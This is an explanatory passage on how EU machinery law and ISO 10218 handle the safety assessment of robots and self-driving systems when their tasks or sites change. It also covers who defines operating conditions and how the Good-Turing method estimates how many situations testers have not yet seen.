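Industrial robots come under different rules from cars. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks within stated limits, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For machines with what the law calls self-evolving behaviour, the assessment must also cover how that behaviour is intended to develop, as far as this can be foreseen. The control system must not make such a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, which is close to a legal version of an operational design domain.

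A later physical or software change to a machine is legally a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain further protective measures necessary. A company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the parts of the machine that the change affects.

Moving a robot to another building does not obviously meet that definition, because nobody has changed the machine. Giving it a new instruction does not obviously meet it either, even though a robot that follows spoken requests can take on a new job that way. EU workplace law partly covers this case by requiring employers to make sure that equipment suits the work. If the equipment's safety depends on how it is installed, a competent person must also inspect it again after it is assembled at a new site.

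ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot as a product and another for its application, which includes the tool, the objects handled, the task and the surroundings. Under the second part, the company that puts these together is responsible for assessing the risks of the whole. An arm that meets the first part and has safely packed towels for years would need a new assessment before it packed knives. Neither the standard nor the Regulation sets a number of trials that a learned policy must pass.

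### Who lists the conditions?

The maker usually knows most about a robot's weaknesses, but it has a commercial reason to describe the domain broadly. Each condition it excludes means fewer customers or working hours, as a pause around school times would have meant fewer rides for Waymo. *Safe, Routine, Ready* calls the company's system a "generalizable Driver" and says local peculiarities are becoming fewer with every city. Waymo also has reasons for caution. It publishes its crash data voluntarily and stopped freeway rides in states that had not ordered it to.

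Even a maker with no such incentive could not write a complete list of conditions, because there will always be some that nobody thought of. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision that few engineers would have anticipated, in which a car followed a police officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. The number of combinations is a smaller obstacle. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have over a million combinations, but eight well-chosen tests are enough to include every setting of every pair at least once.

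Testers can estimate how much they have not yet seen by sorting the situations they meet into kinds. The chance that the next situation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of situations. If 12 kinds were seen exactly once in 300 situations, the chance is about 4%. This estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, applies only to places like those already sampled, and it depends on how finely the testers divide the kinds. A company that expands city by city could treat each city as a trial and publish how many new conditions it found there. Outsiders could use those counts to check whether the surprises really are becoming fewer, but Waymo's announcement does not include them.
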